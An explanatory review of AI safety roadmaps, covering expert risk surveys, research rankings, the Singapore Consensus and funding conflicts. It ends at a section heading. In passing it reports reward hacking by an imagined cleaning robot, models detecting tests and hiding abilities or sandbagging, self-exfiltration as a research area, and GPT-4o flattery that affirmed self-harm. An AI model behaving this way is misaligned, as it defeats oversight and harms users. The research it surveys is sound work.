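# AI safety roadmaps from advocacy and research organisations: their research priorities, policy recommendations and reception

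## What is an AI safety roadmap, and who writes them?

An AI safety roadmap is a published document that recommends an order of work, in research, policy or both, for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. A roadmap that deals only with research questions is a research agenda. Charities, think tanks, universities and campaign groups write most roadmaps. The intended readers are governments, the companies that build AI, and funders choosing between projects. The order of work depends heavily on which harms the authors fear and how soon they expect them. One group may put better testing first, while another may want countries to stop building more powerful systems.

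### Basic terms

Most roadmaps concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some look further ahead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A central worry for both is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave open whose intentions should count, since developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole may want different things. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, the result could be loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop it. The glossary also describes a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

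Developers and outside testers look for such problems with evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which can let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back after release, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters.

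Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Policy proposals often discuss compute because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count far more easily than they can track ideas.

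### Kinds of roadmap

A ranked expert survey combines specialists' separate judgements into one ordered list. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to score areas of technical research, because the overviews then in print described the field without ranking anything in it. A scientific consensus report uses discussion to find priorities that a large and mixed group can accept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as "not a policy document", had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic and Huawei. A report with such varied contributors will tend to leave out points on which they disagree.

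A policy platform is a set of recommendations to a particular government or legislature. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, wrote one for President Trump's AI Action Plan. On its *Policy and Research* page, the institute summarises the platform's aims as protecting the presidency from AI loss of control, promoting AI systems free of ideological agendas, and protecting American workers from replacement. The first aim is a standard concern of AI safety researchers. The other two look like an effort to find common ground with the administration, which is normal in a platform but would be odd in a research agenda.

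Some authors even draft the law they want. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote the full text of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Others write scenarios, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors label it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Readers of a scenario can see what its authors expect to happen at each step and where they think the plan could fail.

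Signed statements are the shortest kind of roadmap, and their influence comes from the number and variety of people who sign them. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

The *International AI Safety Report* is not a roadmap, although it is easy to confuse with one. Governments started it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, to give themselves a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft. Bengio and colleagues review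 what AI systems can do, what harms have occurred or might occur, and how well the known safeguards work. They make no specific policy recommendations, and the panel endorses none. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel, so it is not a full list of what could go wrong with AI. Roadmap writers use the report as a shared reference. The Singapore Consensus, which Yoshua Bengio also helped to steer, describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report, because it lists research to do next rather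 than reviewing what researchers already know.

### From research questions to demands on governments

Before 2023 the best-known roadmaps consisted mostly of open questions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on a 2015 conference, and its text became the basis of a Future of Life Institute open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Russell and colleagues offered examples of worthwhile research and said the list was not complete. Some examples concerned jobs, law and ethics. Others were computer science problems: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification, how to make sure the specification is the right one, how to keep intruders out, and how to keep people in control once the system is running. Choosing the right specification is harder than it sounds. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with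 the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible can do best by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The paper discussed governments mainly as a subject of study. Russell and colleagues asked which policies were worth examining and how to judge them, and suggested enforceability and the ability to reduce risk as two criteria.

Soon afterwards Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, narrowed the field to accidents, by which they meant harm that a system does although nobody intended it. The authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They sorted accidents by where in the design process the mistake lay and arrived at five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

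- The designer may have given the robot the wrong goal. It then knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- The goal may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot cannot ask the owner about every object before throwing it away, so it has to behave well with little supervision (scalable oversight).
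- The robot may go wrong while learning. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem and asked nothing of governments. They deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought discussing extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. But this precision led to a view of accidents centred on technical design. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for what the original definitions did not adequately address in each.

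*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) widened the subject again. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford at the time, distinguished AI safety, which concerns how people build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions around those who build and use it. Many later authors kept this distinction. He divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the ideal arrangements for governing it. He was already concerned about the risks that later campaigns raised, including totalitarian rule that nobody could overturn, war between great powers, and superhuman systems without human values. Yet he told readers not to expect "strong advice about what work to prioritize". He said this was deliberate, because he thought the field needed a vast range of work and that people should specialise in what suited them. Dafoe noted that leaders of governments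 and firms were asking for guidance, and he responded by calling for more research.

The tone changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also listed what any system of AI governance should include: new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures. Three weeks after the letter, it published a separate paper of policy recommendations.

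No pause followed, and Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had not expected companies to stop. Tegmark, who also co-wrote the research priorities that followed the 2015 conference, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that company executives could not stop alone because they were in a "race to the bottom". If he is right, appeals should be directed at those who can bind every company at once, rather than at the companies. By November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had offered a draft text that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The paper notes that few people had tried to write a concrete proposal, despite the interest in international governance.

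In 2016, roadmap authors mostly expected researchers and their funders to act. After 2023, they also expected legislators and diplomats to act, though research agendas continued to appear. Some roadmaps address all these groups at once, such as *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which gives ten priorities for research, policy and practice.

### Authors, funders and interests

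Research institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose staff led the 2025 expert survey, depend largely on philanthropic funding. So does much university work. In 2018 GovAI, Dafoe's centre, thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for their support. Other university authors also work in industry. Of the four who wrote the 2024 list of ten priorities, Eric Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft and Peter Stone was executive director of Sony AI America. Conferences such as the one in Singapore openly include company staff alongside officials, academics and campaigners. People who work at AI companies know the systems best, but they also have reason to prefer recommendations that leave their employers free to keep building.

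Campaign groups depend on public attention, which could tempt them to overstate a danger. The Future of Life Institute has less financial reason than most to do so, because it did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on an endowment. According to its *Finances* page, it spent $46.2 million that year, including $5.8 million on media and outreach. More than half, $26.7 million, went to grants, so the institute is a funder as well as a campaigner. It refuses money from governments and AI companies. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who has no say in its positions and does not share all of them. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, Buterin fears that large political campaigns about AI could end in authoritarian measures or a global backlash.

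The pool of large donors is small. Buterin is also among the biggest contributors listed on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* page, along with Open Philanthropy, the Thiel Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sits on its board and contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Tegmark sat on the steering committee in Singapore. When several roadmaps agree, it therefore helps to check how many separate groups have reached the same view.

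Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it has given away $7 billion, to global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and that most of the money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Semafor expects it to become one of two main channels for a new wave of donations from people who grew rich on AI, and describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Anthropic also funds advocacy directly. In July 2026 it gave a second $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that none of the money goes towards influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026).

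A commentary, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, describes the conflict of interest this creates. Some organisations that assess Anthropic's conduct rely on grants from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company himself in January 2025. The commentary compares this with drug research, where a company that pays for tests of its own products faces disclosure rules and independent review, and finds no such safeguards in AI safety. That is too sweeping, since the Future of Life Institute has a conflict-of-interest policy as well as its ban on AI company money, but these rules do not bind the other groups that write roadmaps.

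## How do experts rank risks and research projects?

Ranking risks is different from ranking research projects, because work on a severe risk can be a poor use of a research budget if nobody knows how to reduce the risk or enough people are already trying. Since 2025, three groups have used numerical scores to rank one or the other. Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland had experts rate 24 risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had experts rate 105 areas of technical research. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, worked with the think tank RAND and others to rank security projects. The Singapore Consensus lists priorities without scoring them. Scores let readers check how a ranking was produced, but in all three cases the results depend heavily on what the groups asked, whom they asked and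 how they combined the answers.

### The risks that worry experts most

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round.

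The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, the written reasons for those ratings, and summaries written with a language model's help.

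For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

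These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
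| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Some of these categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or design a weapon, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

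The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth and the intervals overlap. The choice of measure matters more. If Saeri and colleagues had ranked the risks by their chance of catastrophe, AI systems that pursue their own goals, at about 17%, would have replaced false information in the top five.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel a simpler question, and the ranking changed again. Each expert, whatever their speciality, picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but 20th by severity. The experts may have been giving weight to harms that the severity scale measures poorly, or picking familiar worries from outside their own fields.

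Five risks remained above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12% each; and inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, at 11% each. Several experts gave structural reasons why risks remained high. One argued that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures would do little to reverse that. The environmental harm figure calls for the most caution because it had the fewest raters.

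Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations in only one sentence to avoid steering the experts, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another new laws. With these mitigations, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, one of the largest drops. This could mean that experts think competition is fairly easy to restrain, or only that the estimate started high and had more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

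### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so these figures are not the odds of human extinction. The catastrophic level also included harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. An expert who expected cybercrime using AI to cost $150 billion and kill nobody should have rated that outcome catastrophic.

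Estimates for larger disasters are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as one that kills at least 800 million people.

The summary in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) described the result as a 20% chance that AI could do something "catastrophic" that harms humanity or results in a million deaths. This leaves out the financial threshold and presents an estimate for individual risks as an estimate for AI as a whole.

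The study does not estimate the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and readers cannot calculate it by combining the risks, because the risks overlap and affect one another. A single cyberattack on power grids might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security failures, and a race between companies would make several other risks worse. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high probability that some catastrophe will happen.

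They are less careful about the 10% line. They explain in a footnote that it is only a convenient level for comparing 24 risks, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. Yet in their discussion they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The frameworks they cite there come from dam safety, where engineers can study past failures. Several of the AI risks have no such record, and these were among the risks the experts disagreed about most.

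The panel's estimates may also be too high. The experts know AI risk well but have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research has found that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Each expert rated the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Some experts volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 20% took part, and they may have been more worried than those who did not. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that the results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is a loose test, since an estimate of 20% would pass even if the true figure were 2%.

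The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to the authors, the bank had no influence over the data or the analysis.

### Who should act, and who would be hurt

Saeri and colleagues also asked who is most exposed to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The experts considered seven groups, including developers, users, and people who are affected by AI decisions but may never use the system. They rated users and affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

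This separation is normal in other fields. Airline passengers are harmed when an aircraft fails, but they aren't expected to inspect the engines. In aviation and medicine, though, mandatory standards and legal liability give the responsible parties a strong reason to protect everyone else. Saeri and colleagues point out that such rules are new or missing for AI. They also warn that both responsible groups could fail together, because competition puts a developer that slows down at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

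Not everyone on the panel agreed. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and criminals would use clubs. Another thought the panel assigned too little responsibility to infrastructure companies, because many small developers switch on the bias detection their cloud provider supplies and trust it to work.

Companies that supply compute, cloud services and data received fairly low scores for responsibility. These scores are hard to interpret because a single rating combined whether a group can address a risk, whether it should, and whether it contributes to the harm. A chip supplier might be well able to restrict a dangerous project without having caused it. Compute and data suppliers also shared one category, although they have different powers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence for or against proposals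 to control AI through its chips.

### The research that could help most

The Delphi panel ranked dangers, and nobody asked its members which ones money could reduce. A funder also needs to know an area's tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would buy. In the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked about both, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

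- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Both averages must be high for an area to score well. For example, averages of 5 and 2 give 10 points, while 4 and 4 give 16.

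O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers that they had used as examples of work in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied, or about 10%. Each respondent chose the fields he or she knew and rated areas within them. This produced 546 assessments, or about five per area. The top five were:

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
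|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

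First place depends on three people's ratings of importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the average would have been 4.67 and the promise score 19.83, putting the area third. If two had, it would have come sixth. The exact positions therefore deserve little weight, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional".

The survey's main message, that funders should pay for ways to spot dangerous abilities early, does not depend on a handful of replies. If we exclude every area with fewer than nine ratings on either question, monitoring of AI agents ranks first, detection of hidden abilities second, and better evaluation methods in general third. Detection of hidden abilities, which includes cases where a model deliberately does badly on a test, had 16 raters, more than any other area, and they agreed unusually closely.

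The ranking may still depend on who replied. People who chose to rate the science of evaluation probably work on it, and researchers tend to think their own subject matters. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this. This bias cannot explain every ranking, however. At least ten people rated the use of control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, and it came 72nd out of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. Letting respondents choose which areas to rate also makes another result that O'Brien and colleagues stress unsurprising, that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

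The formula also cannot record that research might do harm. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities would help developers create them, which could cancel out the safety benefit. A respondent with that concern could give the area a low importance score, but the lowest possible score is 1, so its promise score would still be positive.

O'Brien and colleagues list separately the areas with high importance and much lower tractability. Most of them concern security:

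- controlling who can reach a model, and through what interfaces (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability)
- making sure nobody has tampered with the chips and software that an AI system depends on (4.57 and 3.00)
- protecting a model's trained parameters, or weights, and the keys to them (4.50 and 3.25)
- running models inside protected hardware, known as confidential computing (4.57 and 3.43)
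- preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems (4.00 and 2.75)
- detecting altered models or poisoned training data (4.00 and 3.00)

The remaining three are attempts to understand or direct a model's thinking: how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50), how to get a model to reveal what it knows (4.25 and 3.25), and how to train stronger systems using weaker ones (4.00 and 3.22). A low score means that respondents doubted $10 million would achieve much in an area, not that the area should be abandoned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to fund the security work, through larger programmes lasting two to five years.

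### Security projects: important or cheap?

The third exercise covers only security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out 18 priority areas for protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. They first drew up a list of 60 possible projects with the help of five interviews. Fourteen workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then added ideas and scored each project for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for similar existing work. The final pool had 68 projects.

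From these figures Gekker and colleagues calculated a second score:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" here includes the difficulty of organising and coordinating a project as well as its price. The last part of the formula adjusts for crowding. If three groups are already working on a problem, a new one would be the fourth and would get a quarter of the value. This crudely assumes that every group is equally useful, but avoiding that assumption would probably have required studying each group. The count of existing groups also matters a great deal for neglected problems, because a project's score halves if it seemed to have no rivals and somebody then finds one. Gekker and colleagues could count only public work, so they may have missed projects inside companies and intelligence agencies. They say the count influenced the overall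 ranking less than importance or effort did.

The treatment of importance is more unusual. Participants scored projects from 1 to 5, and the authors converted those scores afterwards, to match the wording of the guide they had given to participants:

| Participant's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted score | –10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The conversion has a sensible rationale, since the best projects may be many times more valuable than merely good ones, and a plain scale from 1 to 5 hides that. Unlike the IAPS formula, it also allows a project to count as harmful. But it gives anyone who awards a 5 a lot of influence over the average. If nine members of a ten-person panel give a project a 3 and one gives it a 5, its converted average is 10.9. If all ten give another project a 4, its converted average is 10. The second project ranks lower, although its average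 on the original scale is higher (4.0 against 3.2).

The conversion also changed which project came first on the real list. Gekker and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations precise enough to recover the individual ratings. Nine people rated the winning project, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. Eleven people rated confidential computing, and four gave it a 5 and seven a 4. On the original scale, confidential computing beats deterrence by 4.36 to 4.00. After conversion, deterrence wins by 46.89 to 42.73, because the seven 4s lower confidential computing's average much more. With plain averages, six of the other nine projects in the top ten would have finished ahead of deterrence.

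Gekker and colleagues print two lists of ten, after merging some closely related projects:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Online hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing of threat and incident information | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Incident response playbooks |
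| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how an AI system might attack its own host |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing of threat and incident information |
| 7 | Audit protocols for AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI abilities could affect society |
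| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Background checks for sensitive staff |

The left-hand list consists largely of government action and difficult engineering, while much of the right-hand list consists of documents that a small team could write. The resource hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, although its converted importance is only 8.75, less than if every participant had given it a 4. Confidential computing has nearly five times the hub's importance but scores 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, against the hub's 2.29. Across the projects in these lists, importance varies by a factor of about five and cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 100, so the right-hand list mostly reflects how much effort a project needs and how crowded its area is. A charity with one spare employee might reasonably start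 with that list, but a government that did so would be neglecting the problems that the same experts considered most serious.

Two areas appear in both lists, and audit protocols should be a third. They had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness, 1.74, but the authors left them out of the printed list and explained the omission in an appendix. Before the merging, audit protocols were the only project in the top ten on both measures, which arguably makes them the paper's strongest recommendation.

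Irregular also sells them as a service. Three of the authors work for the company, including two co-founders who own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from several recommendations, including those on red-teaming, audits, partnerships and standards. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and could benefit from the proposals on agents' access, risk management and mathematical proof. Together, these recommendations and proposals cover at least seven of the 18 areas.

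To manage these conflicts of interest, RAND had the paper examined by independent reviewers who had no financial interest in the outcome and read the full disclosure first. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is more than most roadmaps offer, but the reviewers examined a finished paper and could not change who came to the workshop or what was on the starting list. The second list omits audits, which at least does not look like an attempt to promote the companies' services.

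The IAPS respondents also judged confidential computing and protecting model weights to be important but hard to advance with a small budget. This agreement is more persuasive than either ranking alone because the two exercises used different panels and formulas.

### How the set-up changes a ranking

These groups chose very different thresholds for harm. The IAPS survey counts a harm as severe from 100 deaths, while the Delphi study counts an event as a catastrophe only from 1 million. In the IAPS survey, research that would prevent an attack with 200 victims can therefore get the same importance score of 5 as research that would prevent human extinction. The Delphi study's threshold means that repeated smaller disasters hardly count.

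Saeri and colleagues had planned to count any loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but they raised the threshold to $100 billion after people testing the survey objected that $10 billion was too low. Some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that in a year, so under the original threshold experts on those risks could have reported a catastrophe as nearly certain. The change left a gap in the scale, and a loss of $50 billion now fits no level. The scale measures harm to people and their institutions, but not to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts, and they warn that its low scores do not show that experts think it unimportant.

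The assumed budget can change a project's rank just as much. Access control had one of the highest importance scores in the IAPS survey but ranked 44th for promise, because respondents did not think $10 million would achieve much. If O'Brien and colleagues had asked about $200 million, and tractability had risen from 2.75 to 4.25 as a result, the promise score would have risen from 13.06 to 20.19, level with third place. The best options for a large foundation or a government are therefore likely to differ from those at the top of the published table.

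Short time horizons favour work that produces results quickly. Two years is long enough to build a new set of tests but may be too short for basic theory, and the IAPS respondents ranked theoretical work on how neural networks learn last. The Delphi study's five-year horizon suits sudden harms better than gradual ones. Saeri and colleagues considered horizons of 10 or 15 years but decided the answers would be too uncertain to be useful. Rankings also go out of date. The IAPS respondents had answered by March 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues noted within months that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had already raised new questions.

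The rankings also reflect who took part. About 79% of the Delphi experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company. Half of the security workshop's participants came from industry. In the IAPS survey, 84% of those who described their expertise were in machine learning or computer science, and just one worked for a government. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including tests of whether AI can automate AI research and every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability.

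## What technical research do scientists across countries agree is needed?

The experts in those surveys scored risks and projects separately and did not have to agree. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus worked on a single text, although many work for competing companies or come from competing countries. Singapore brought them together in April 2025 and May 2026, and a new edition followed each meeting. Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI but not policy research.

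Singapore also wanted other governments to use the 2025 edition. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of its Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the edition as a common language for countries that want to coordinate research and regulation, including Singapore's neighbours in Southeast Asia. They say it is open to revision and invite further comments.

### How the Consensus is written

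A committee of eight academics drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), starting from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other agendas and reviews. These included documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British and American governments, as well as the MIT repository that later supplied the Delphi study's list of risks. More than 100 conference participants from 11 countries then commented on the draft over several rounds, in writing and in person. The final text came out on 8 May 2025, 12 days after the conference.

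The 2026 edition updates that text and followed much the same process. The committee grew to 14 people, including four from universities and laboratories in China and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The Chinese contributors changed more. They came mostly from universities and research institutes in 2025, but in 2026 staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei took part, alongside staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek and US federal agencies are missing from the list of contributors, although a think tank under China's industry ministry had two people on it.

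"Consensus" has a fairly weak meaning here. The published accounts of the process mention no vote and no rule for deciding when the group had agreed. Presumably a topic stayed in unless someone objected strongly enough to get it removed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but say that contributors disagree about how to rank them. A funder can therefore use the list to find topics that many well-informed people think are worth studying, but not to decide which to pay for first. Contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so neither Huawei nor Anthropic has promised to do any of this research. Because the first draft drew on agendas already in print, the process probably favoured established ideas over new ones.

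### Finding out what a system can do

The 2026 edition has four pillars: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Risk assessment comes first because developers and regulators use its results to decide whether to release a system.

One of its research problems is measuring how much an AI system would help an attacker. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to the system and compare their performance on a task with that of a group without access. This can reveal more than testing the model's knowledge, because a model may know a great deal about viruses without making a novice more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models have outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Neither finding shows how much a real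 attacker would gain, so Bengio and colleagues want more uplift studies, along with practical thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities pose an unacceptable risk.

Tests also tend to understate danger because they record only the worst behaviour that testers manage to provoke. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how readily a version of GPT-4o agreed with users, and the model later affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers can get closer to the worst case by testing a version without the usual training to refuse requests, or by slightly altering the model's internal numerical values to see whether hidden abilities appear. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established method yet gives high confidence about how badly a model could behave.

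Testing is even harder when a model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently produced text saying it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Possible remedies include removing clues that reveal a test and monitoring for suspicious behaviour during the test.

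AI companies worry that outside testers with full access could leak a model, while testers don't want companies to see their questions in advance. Bengio and colleagues call for secure facilities where the tester cannot copy the model's parameters and the company cannot tell exactly which tests the tester is running. They think such facilities are possible, but engineers still have to build them and work out how much access each kind of test requires.

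Some risks become visible only after an AI system is released. Researchers who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Public posts are easy to collect, but they leave out people who never post.

### Building systems that are harder to misuse

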